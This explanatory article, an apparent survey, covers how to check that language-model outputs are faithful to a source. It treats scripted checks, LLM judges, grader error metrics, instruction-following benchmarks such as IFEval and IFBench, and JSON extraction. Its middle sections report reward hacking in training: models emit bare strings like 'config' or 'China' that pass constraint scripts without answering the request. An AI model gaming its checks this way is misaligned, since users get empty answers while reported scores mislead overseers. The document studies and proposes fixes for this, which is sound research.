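# Checking that a language model's output is faithful to its source when format, counts and length are already right

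## What a script can check and what faithfulness to a source means

Language models summarise medical notes, copy figures from contracts into databases and answer questions from search results. In each of these jobs, the output should represent a source, which may be a text, record, recording or statement. The output is faithful if every statement in it follows from the source. A faithful output can still be incorrect, meaning that some of its statements are not true of the world, as when a summary of a mistaken news article repeats the mistake.

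Developers usually begin with scripted checks, which are deterministic programs that test surface properties of the output, such as whether it is valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), stays within a word limit or contains certain keywords. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes grading by code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but also brittle, because code rejects valid answers that depart from the expected pattern.

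Checks of format, length or keywords can be brittle, but even a robust one cannot test faithfulness, because it examines only the output and never compares it with the source.

### Four summaries of one drug trial

Suppose the source is one sentence: "In the trial, 40 of 200 patients improved on the drug and 38 of 200 improved on placebo." The improvement rate was 20% on the drug and 19% on placebo, a difference of two patients. A developer asks for a JSON object with one text field, which must be at most 20 words long and contain "patients", "drug" and "improved". All four summaries below meet these requirements.

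| Label | Text of the summary | Claims compared with the source | Faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Of 200 patients on the drug, 40 improved; of 200 on placebo, 38 improved. | Both supported | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Swapped | Of 200 patients on the drug, 38 improved; of 200 on placebo, 40 improved. | Both contradicted | No | 0 of 2 |
| Added | Of 200 patients on the drug, 40 improved; of 200 on placebo, 38 improved. The trial lasted 12 weeks. | Two supported, one unsupported | No | 2 of 2 |
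| Drug-only | Of 200 patients on the drug, 40 improved. | Supported | Yes | 1 of 2 |

A claim is one statement in the output that the source could support or contradict. It is supported if it follows from the source, contradicted if it conflicts with the source, and unsupported if it does neither. Coverage is the share of the source's essential facts that the output contains.

The swapped summary has the same words and number of characters as the complete one, yet it makes the placebo look better than the drug. If the trial did last 12 weeks and its public registration gives that length, the claim in the added summary is true, but someone who has only the source cannot tell it from an invention. The drug-only summary makes a single claim, which the source supports, but it still misleads because a reader will probably credit the drug with 40 improvements when almost as many patients improved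 without it. Checking claims against the source cannot catch this, so omission needs its own measure. For AI research agents, Anthropic likewise separates groundedness checks, which test whether retrieved sources support the claims, from coverage checks, which test for the key facts that a good answer must include.

A more complex script could check that every number in the output also appears in the source. This would reject the added summary, because 12 isn't in the source, but accept the swapped one. The script could instead require "40" soon after "drug". That would catch the swap, but only because a person had already read the source and written the answer into the script. It would also wrongly reject "one in five patients on the drug improved".

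Matching works well when the right answer is short and known in advance. In *FAIRP* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that retrieve material before they answer, human annotators marked 300 answers as right or wrong. Rule-based matching agreed with them on 93.7% of the answers, and an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade answers, agreed on 92.0%. Matching does worse as answers get longer and more freely worded. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compares exact matching with an LLM judge on 171,228 answers. The judge gave credit where exact matching gave none on 32.0% of them.

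Some scripts do take the source as input and count the words that the output shares with it. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested one such measure, ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. On 2,000 summaries, it barely separated faithful from hallucinated ones. Its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated text as more suspect than a random faithful one, was 0.563, where chance gives 0.5. In question answering and dialogue, the hallucinated answers tended to share more words with the source than the faithful ones did, so high overlap doesn't show that an output is faithful. The benchmark's makers produced the hallucinated texts by prompting ChatGPT for plausible but incorrect content, and a model's unprompted errors may overlap differently.

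### Where support ends

The sentence "20% of patients on the drug improved" does not appear in the source, but it follows by division. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early and large human study of the problem, fits the definitions above because it does not count a paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as a hallucination.

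Automatic metrics may draw the line elsewhere. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a test of RAGAS, an established faithfulness metric, on twenty responses that the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS gave every response less than a full score, including the five that the author considered free of added claims. It treated advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Twenty responses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a metric of this kind could mark down the 20%.

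Many studies use "hallucination" to mean content that the source does not support, content that it contradicts, or both. Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the model-written summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from these 2020 systems were also factually wrong.

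Adding information that the source doesn't contain is usually, but not always, a fault. The BBC's own summary of an article about the London mayoral election correctly gave the year as 2016, which the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and make a better summary, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract contains has good reason to reject even true additions.

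### Faithful and correct as two different tests

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the difference in two formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let *a* be an answer and *R* the reference text, which serves as the source. *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* provides sufficient evidence for claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* means that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts *c*. Each formula gives 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise.

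y_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if there is a claim *c* in *a* such that *R* ⊭ *c*

y_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if there is a claim *c* in *a* such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or such that *c* is verifiable and not true

"Verifiable" means specific enough to look up, like a date, a name or a number. For the drug trial, both formulas give 0 for the complete summary and 1 for the swapped one. They differ on the added summary, where y_faith is 1 because the source provides no evidence for the 12 weeks, and y_fact is 0 because the 12 weeks are true. Both give 0 for the drug-only summary because neither has a term for omissions.

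To find out which test automatic graders apply in practice, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public question sets and had three small open models answer each one. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for correctness, using outside sources such as Wikipedia when the short reference answer did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

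Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it barred outside knowledge. Under another prompt, judges were told to count only contradicted or factually false claims, and that absence from the reference is not contradiction. For GPT-5.4, then a frontier OpenAI model, switching from the first definition to the second raised kappa with the human labels from 0.31 to 0.78, from 0.24 to 0.77 and from 0.02 to 0.62 on the three sets of answers. On the set with the lowest agreement, GPT-5.4 under the faithfulness prompt had flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator considered free of hallucination.

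The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, so the gain might have come from the extra guidance. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by writing each definition in both a terse and a structured form. The two faithfulness prompts reached kappas of 0.41 and 0.31, and the two correctness prompts reached 0.71 and 0.74, so the gain came from the definition. They also took answers that both annotators had passed and cut them down to the core answer. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones.

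Not every judge moved like this. Claude Opus 4.7 started at kappas of 0.69 to 0.74 under the faithfulness prompt and ended at 0.71 to 0.76. This consistency makes it reliable for checking correctness but is worrying for checking faithfulness, because its labels still tracked truth when the prompt called for flagging whatever the reference did not support. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, erred in the opposite direction, passing 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers in one set under the correctness prompt.

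The flagged answers in this study are errors only if the goal is correctness. The human labels measure correctness, so the figures don't show how well any judge detects unfaithfulness. The references were also very short, often a name or a few words, so almost any full sentence would add something to them. A summary of a long report is less likely to add true information that its source lacks. With long sources too, two graders can both report "hallucinations" while counting different things, and a one-sentence change in the prompt is enough to cause this.

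### What makes a grader independent

A grader is any person or model, other than the one that wrote the output, that compares the output with its source. Besides LLM judges, developers use entailment classifiers, which are smaller models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A grader's verdict is useful only if the grader does not make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the output.

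The first step is choosing who grades the output. The checklist in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, includes using a judge from a different model family than the writer, hiding from the judge which experimental condition produced each output, and validating its judgments against a sample of human ones. Some judges favour outputs from their own family. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) measures this bias as the rate at which a judge wrongly accepts outputs from its own family minus the rate at which it wrongly accepts all others.

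A grader also needs the whole source, and truncation is easy to overlook. Faujdar and Kadvani gave an entailment classifier only the first 800 characters of each document, though the median document in their summarisation test was 3,458 characters long. The AUC was 0.567, close to guessing. When they split the documents into chunks and compared each sentence of the summary with every chunk, the same classifier reached 0.683 but used about twenty times as much computation.

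The grader should not, however, see the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning. In one test, 23.2% of the answers were correct. The small model Qwen3-8B judged 57.8% of the answers correct when it saw only the answers, and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning.

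Seeing the reasoning sometimes made stronger judges more accurate. On the same answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, though it also rejected more correct answers than before. But every judge passed more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger writer. When Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning and left the answers unchanged, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, so the verdicts depended heavily on how well the reasoning read. These judges had no source and relied on what they already knew. The effect may be smaller for a grader that can check the answer against the source, but such a grader still doesn't need the reasoning, which isn't part of the source.

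### Measuring a grader's errors

A grader can pass an unfaithful output, which is a false acceptance, or reject a faithful one, which is a false alarm. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which two judges screened the same 1,000 responses for safety violations, of which there were 83. The arithmetic is the same for faithfulness, so the table replaces "violating" with "unfaithful".

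| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful and flagged | 63 | 47 |
| Unfaithful but passed (false acceptance) | 20 | 36 |
| Faithful but flagged (false alarm) | 133 | 69 |
| Faithful and passed | 784 | 848 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unfaithful, which is 63 of 196 for Judge A. Recall is the share of unfaithful outputs that the grader flags, which is 63 of 83 for Judge A. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it ignores the 784 outputs that Judge A rightly passed. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. When unfaithful outputs are rare, a grader can score high accuracy without catching any of them. A program that passed everything would score 0.92 here, higher than both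 judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of faithful outputs that the grader passes, so the same program would score 0.5.

Kappa equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Judge A agrees with the true labels on 84.7% of the outputs. A rater who flagged the same share of outputs at random would agree on 75.4%, so Judge A's kappa is 0.38. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa for this purpose because its value depends on how rare unfaithful outputs are, and because it was designed to compare two fallible raters rather than a rater with the truth.

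They prefer balanced accuracy, and therefore Judge A, although Judge B scores higher on F1, accuracy and kappa. Their argument is about comparing models. The rate of unfaithful outputs that a judge reports equals recall × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the true rate. If two models' true rates differ by 10 percentage points, their reported rates will differ by 6.1 points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B, so Judge A understates the difference less. For a single model with a true rate of 8.3%, however, Judge B's reported rate is closer, at 11.6% compared with Judge A's 19.6%.

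Precision and recall also depend on which verdict counts as positive. *ChronoPlay* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, as a judge of faithfulness, reached a precision of 96.3%, a recall of 78.2% and an F1 of 86.3% against the majority vote of three experts. Here a positive is an answer that passes. The high precision means that few of the passed answers were unfaithful, which is easy to achieve when most answers are faithful. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.0%, the percentages fit a sample of 150 answers in which the experts rejected 17 and the judge passed four of those 17. This suggests that the judge passes nearly one in four unfaithful answers, though the estimate is rough because the number is so small.

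## Instruction-following benchmarks that score constraints and ignore the answer

Some widely used instruction-following benchmarks give a model a request, such as a question to answer, with one or more constraints on the response, such as a word limit. A script checks whether the response meets the constraints, but nothing checks whether it answers the request.

IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, made this design popular. Each of its 541 prompts has one to three constraints, drawn from 25 templates that cover features such as length, keywords, letter case and format. Each template has a short Python function. If a prompt requires a certain word at least three times, the function counts how often the word appears in the response and returns true or false.

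By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. They built a harder benchmark, IFBench, from 58 new constraint types, such as including exactly *N* numbers or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added these constraints to 300 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and human annotators checked that each constraint was compatible with its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

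Both benchmarks have a strict and a loose score. For the strict score, the functions run on the response as written. For the loose score, they also run on versions with the first line, the last line or certain font markers removed, so that an opening pleasantry doesn't cause a failure. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. None of these figures depends on whether the response answers the request.

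### Constraint satisfaction and response quality

Artificial Analysis, a popular site for comparing models, rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, according to Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. To find out what those scores leave out, they ran frontier models on IFBench and measured both constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction is the loose prompt-level accuracy. For response quality, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol separately rated how well each response answers the request, from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean of their ratings.

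Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. In a follow-up comparison, every model received high ratings when the prompt contained only the request, so these models were not simply worse at answering. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to a request with a substantive explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success but the judges rated 2.00.

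Part of the pattern may be harmless. A constraint can make a good answer harder to write, so the most compliant models would in any case lose some quality relative to models that ignore it. That does not excuse the DeepSeek response, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

The ratings also have weaknesses. The judges give one score for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and their prompt also mentions conformity to the constraints, so the score does not measure only how well the response answers the request. Yoon and colleagues do not compare the judges with human raters. Small differences in the ratings may therefore be unreliable, but a response such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," plainly explains nothing, whatever its rating.

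### Turning the check into a reward

A script that scores responses can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used constraint-checking functions to do the scoring. They trained on IFEval's constraints plus 29 new types, called IFTrain, which they kept separate from those in IFBench.

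After training, a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also gave higher ratings to the model from before training when it judged how well responses answered the benchmark requests with the constraints removed.

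One example shows how a model can get better at meeting constraints while its answers get worse. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

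Yoon and colleagues found signs of the same problem in OLMo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. They compared three checkpoints trained on human or model preferences with their successors after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison alone cannot show that the constraint scripts caused the decline.

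Their training runs are better evidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B, using 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints. With scripts as the only reward, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

Quality fell most, by an average of 2.05 points, on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times. One such prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function and forbade using any word more than five times. Before training, the model wrote a short, adequate explanation that met the constraint and received a 7. After training, it wrote only the word "config", which also met the constraint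 and received a 1.

### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The aim is to produce responses that are probable given both the request and the constraints:

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

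log p(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log p(*y* | *x*)

The first term is high when the response meets the constraints, and the second is high when the response is a likely reply to the request alone. A scripted reward replaces the first term with the share of constraints met and leaves out the second. Both "config" and a proper explanation meet the constraint, so they earn the same reward. Only the second term separates them, because "config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks what a function does.

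One can estimate the second term with the model itself. Reinforcement learning usually keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model, to limit how far the trained model drifts. Yoon and colleagues show this copy the request without the constraints and compute the average log-probability that it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response:

ℓ(*y*; *x*) = (1/|*y*|) Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

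Here |*y*| is the number of tokens, π is the reference model's probability, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the response before token *t*. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, ℓ averaged −1.50 before training, or a typical probability of 22% per token. After training on scripts alone, it averaged −5.91, or 0.3% per token.

Simply adding a bonus for high likelihood doesn't work, because repetitive text is easy to predict and the model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Likelihood rose above its original level, while quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with scripts alone.

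### How CALIF restores it

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the reference model writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Both receive a score for likelihood given the request alone. The score of the constrained response, ℓ₀, is the lower bound, and the score of the unconstrained response, ℓ₁, is the upper bound. During training, the reward for a response with likelihood ℓ is:

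- *r* if ℓ < ℓ₀
- *r* + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and *r* > 0
- 0 otherwise

where *r* is the share of constraints met and α is a fixed bonus, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, a response keeps *r* up to ℓ₁ and gets nothing above it.

Suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.8 and ℓ₁ is −1.2 for some prompt, and that three responses each meet all the constraints. A one-word response with a likelihood of −6 earns 1, a full answer at −1.5 earns 1.1, and a repetitive response at −0.7 earns 0. The training prompts have at most five constraints, each worth at least 0.2, which is more than the bonus, so an empty response that meets one more constraint than a full answer still earns more. At this setting, the bonus mainly decides between responses that meet the same number of constraints.

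Removing either bound brings one of the two failures back, as results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Scripts only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Scripts and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
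| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by an average of 0.28 points instead of 2.05. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the CALIF and scripts-only responses in pairs, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first one shown. CALIF won 1,065 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213.

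The gains carried over to three benchmarks that grade with written criteria rather than scripts alone. CALIF beat the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with the scripts-only reward did so in 14. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from the reference model was simpler but much less effective. With a penalty strong enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction reached only 23.00.

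CALIF improved constraint satisfaction by less than half as much as scripts alone did. Some of the extra gain from scripts presumably came from empty responses, so losing that part does no harm, but the averages don't show how large it was. In CALIF's favour, the judges had no part in its reward, so training could not have directly optimised the model for their ratings. When Yoon and colleagues added a judge to the reward, using the same prompt as in the evaluation, quality ratings were generally higher than with CALIF, but constraint satisfaction was lower.

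High likelihood also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one example, a CALIF-trained model's explanation of relativistic speed scored 7, up from 5 before training, but it wrongly attributes time dilation and increasing mass to the formula for adding velocities. A small model can assign a fairly high likelihood to a false statement, and its own likelihood score then won't penalize the error.

### Putting the content into the reward

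A more direct approach is to reward the content of the answer too. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. One run used IFTrain, whose purely lexical reward was 1 if a response met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The other used LIFT-Train, a set of document-writing tasks whose rewards also include content requirements, such as covering the origins of a sports tournament.

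On the IFTrain run, the median response to 200 held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by training step 180 and to 18 by step 390. At the end, 38% of the responses had fewer than 30 words and still received a reward of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution and allowed no word to appear more than four times. The response "China" received the full reward. On the LIFT-Train run, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words received a reward of 0.8 or more.

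Document-writing tasks produce longer responses than the general requests in IFTrain, which could explain some of the difference. Goldstein and colleagues therefore trained on tasks without an outline, phrased much like IFTrain's prompts, and again the responses did not collapse in length. The topics still differed, so the control isn't perfect. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark outside both training sets, training on IFTrain lowered the score from 0.392 to 0.374, while training on LIFT-Train raised it to 0.401. These changes are small, and the collapse in length is stronger evidence.

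An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, checks the content requirements. Goldstein and colleagues tested it on 305 pairs of a requirement and a response that human annotators had labelled. Its macro-F1 was 0.73, the average of an F1 of about 0.90 for recognising met requirements and 0.56 for recognising unmet ones. The judge wrongly rejected only 6 of 227 valid responses but accepted 45 of 78 invalid ones. It accepted 68 of the 78 when it received the whole document instead of the relevant section.

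The scripts also keep more influence than Goldstein and colleagues suggest. They write that a response which meets every formatting constraint without real content earns almost nothing, but their formula averages keyword, language and letter-case checks together with the content requirements. On tasks without an outline, where the two kinds of constraint are about equally common, such a response could earn roughly half the reward, though half is still enough to make writing the document worthwhile.

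### Other ways to reward an answer

Reward hacking of this kind also appears in commercial work. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian-language model that serves more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech. During training, one prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 Americans would be expected to have allergies if one in five do. It also required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model wrote the seven letters, one per line, and left out the answer, which is 50. Average reward rose during this training while average response length fell sharply.

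Tsymboi and colleagues fixed this with a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. For responses that pass at least one check, Pyatkin and colleagues had already proposed adding 1 to the scripted reward if the reward model's score is above a fixed threshold and subtracting 0.5 if it is not. Tsymboi and colleagues instead set the threshold separately for each prompt, at the average score of eight responses from a larger model. This matters because the same score may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one.

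IntentCheck, from *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), is stricter. An LLM judge works out what the user wants and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 if the response passes this test and every other check, and 0 otherwise. To measure reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts that invite known shortcuts, such as copying the placeholder "title" when asked for a blog title in angle brackets. They kept these prompts out of the reward so that the model could not learn to avoid detection.

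Training on scripts alone raised the hack rate, the share of traps that catch the model, to as high as 65.74%. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with it, but also had a high hack rate. The traps use fixed patterns, so the true hack rate could be higher if a model finds other shortcuts.

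*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a script to check length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to check softer constraints such as style and content. It averages the two verdicts to get the reward. To test this split, Peng and colleagues had each method pick the response that better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke a length, format or keyword constraint, the script chose correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke a style or content constraint, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. Replacing the script with an LLM judge would therefore lose accuracy on length, format and keywords. But QwQ-32B checks only the listed constraints, so an empty response can pass if none of them requires an answer.

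Expert-written criteria can close that gap. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 1,645 prompts, each with up to 20 criteria that the prompt's author wrote and other experts reviewed. OpenAI's o3-mini checks the response against each criterion separately, and the response must meet all of them. He, Li and colleagues also trained a model to write criteria for new prompts, because experts cannot write them for a large training set.

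Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, likewise have a model write the criteria in advance. Their reward combines separate scores between 0 and 1 for the criteria, scripted constraints and overall quality. With equal weights, it is the average of the three.

The table shows the scores these methods give to two responses that pass every script, assuming the judge or reward model makes no mistakes. The methods use different scales, so the scores in the last two columns are comparable only within a row.

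| Method | What tests the answer | Empty response | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts only | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| CALIF | Likelihood given the request | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues; Tsymboi and colleagues | Reward model | 0.5 | 2 |
| LIFT, tasks without an outline | LLM judge with content requirements | About 0.5 | 1 |
| VerIF | LLM judge with soft constraints | 0.5, or 1 if no soft constraint catches it | 1 |
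| Weng and colleagues, equal weights | LLM judge with criteria and an overall rating | 0.33 | 1 |
| IntentCheck | LLM judge of the user's intent | 0 | 1 |
| AdvancedIF, as a benchmark | LLM judge with expert criteria | 0 | 1 |

A large gap helps only if the judge detects the empty response. IntentCheck gives that response full marks whenever the judge misses it, while CALIF's smaller gap doesn't depend on a judge. A judge should easily catch obviously empty responses like "config", but plausible text that misses a requirement is harder to catch, as LIFT's 45 wrongly accepted responses show.

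### Answering a request and being faithful to a source

All of these studies test whether a response answers the request, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness to a source. The drug-trial summary that swapped the two groups' results still reads as a summary of the trial, so a judge could easily decide that it does what the user asked. CALIF might not penalise it much either, because the swap makes only a few tokens less likely and averaging over a long response would dilute the difference.

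The content requirements in LIFT don't involve a source either. The judge receives a short description of the task, one requirement and the relevant text. If the text should cover the origins of a tournament, an invented founding date can satisfy the requirement unless the judge happens to detect the error. Yoon and colleagues did ask their judge whether the facts are correct, but this tests correctness rather than faithfulness to a source, and the judge must often rely on its own knowledge. In AdvancedIF, He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that test factuality so that the benchmark would measure only instruction following.

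Better grading of constraints can help with factual errors, but apparently less than with instruction following. Weng and colleagues tested their combined reward on RewardBench 2, where a grader must pick the best response. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, accuracy on precise instruction following rose from 34.4% to 53.8%, and accuracy on factuality from 61.5% to 67.7%. With the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the gains were 9.2 and 2.7 points. To reward faithfulness itself, a developer would have to check the response's claims against the source.

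## Data extraction: valid JSON with wrong values

Companies use language models to turn emails, invoices and meeting notes into database records. Developers describe the fields of each record in a JSON schema, a set of rules for the output, so that the program storing the record can handle them. In the JSON Schema (2020) specification, the keyword "type" restricts a value to a type such as text, number, integer or list, and "enum" restricts it to a fixed set of values. Other keywords make a field required, set a minimum or require text to match a pattern. An output is schema-valid if it obeys every rule. According to IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a later draft from an internet standards body, a program can check this without fetching any other data, such as the source.

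### One support ticket

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 synthetic workplace emails. In one email, Aiko Tanaka reports that she cannot open the shared drives. The table shows three fields of the record for that email, with made-up errors in the last column.

| Field | Rule in the schema | Value in the email | Wrong value that also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
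| EmployeeID | Any text | XY729B | XY792B |
| IssueSeverity | Any text | High | Low |
| ReportDate | Digits in the form 00.00.0000 | 05.10.2023 | 10.05.2023 |

The date pattern would even accept 99.99.2023. A stricter schema could reject that date and limit the severity to High, Medium or Low, but it would still accept "Low" when the correct value is "High". A schema that allowed only "High" would catch this error, but it would also reject correct values for emails with a different severity.

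### How constrained decoding works

A model that has only read the schema in its prompt may still break it. Constrained decoding prevents this. As OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can follow which. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema requires an object with one field called "value", the output can start with an opening brace, but a second brace is not allowed after `{"val`. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so engines such as XGrammar work out most of the allowed tokens in advance, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes.

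Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the step as a formula. If P(*s*) is the model's probability for token *s*, and *Z* is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is:

P′(*s*) = P(*s*) / *Z* if the grammar allows *s*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model must fill in the length of a 30-minute meeting, and the schema requires an integer. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "30", 0.3 to "180" and 0.2 to a quotation mark, which would begin a string. The software removes the quotation mark and divides the other probabilities by 0.8, so "30" rises to 0.625 and "180" to 0.375. The right value is only 1.67 times as likely as the wrong one, both before and after this change.

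OpenAI reported that constrained decoding raised GPT-4o's schema validity on a company test from 93% to 100%, but warned that the values inside the JSON could still be wrong.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often extracted values are wrong. It tested 21 models on 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on document images and 115 based on recorded meetings. For each record, the model received a source, a question and a schema. Images and recordings were supplied as written transcripts, so poor vision or hearing could not lower the scores. People wrote the reference answers with help from a language model. Checks of the Wikipedia records suggested that about 3% still contained errors, and the team corrected those it found.

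A script splits each answer into its individual values and compares them with the reference:

value accuracy = reference values that the output matches exactly / all reference values

If the reference has "American" for Hal Ashby and the output has "United States", that value scores 0. If the other two values match, value accuracy is 2/3. A correct list item in the wrong position also scores 0. An output that breaks the schema scores 0 throughout.

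The table shows the most accurate model for each kind of source. The last column is value accuracy divided by the share of valid outputs, which excludes the zeros given for invalid JSON.

| Source | Model | Schema-valid | Value accuracy | Value accuracy in valid outputs |
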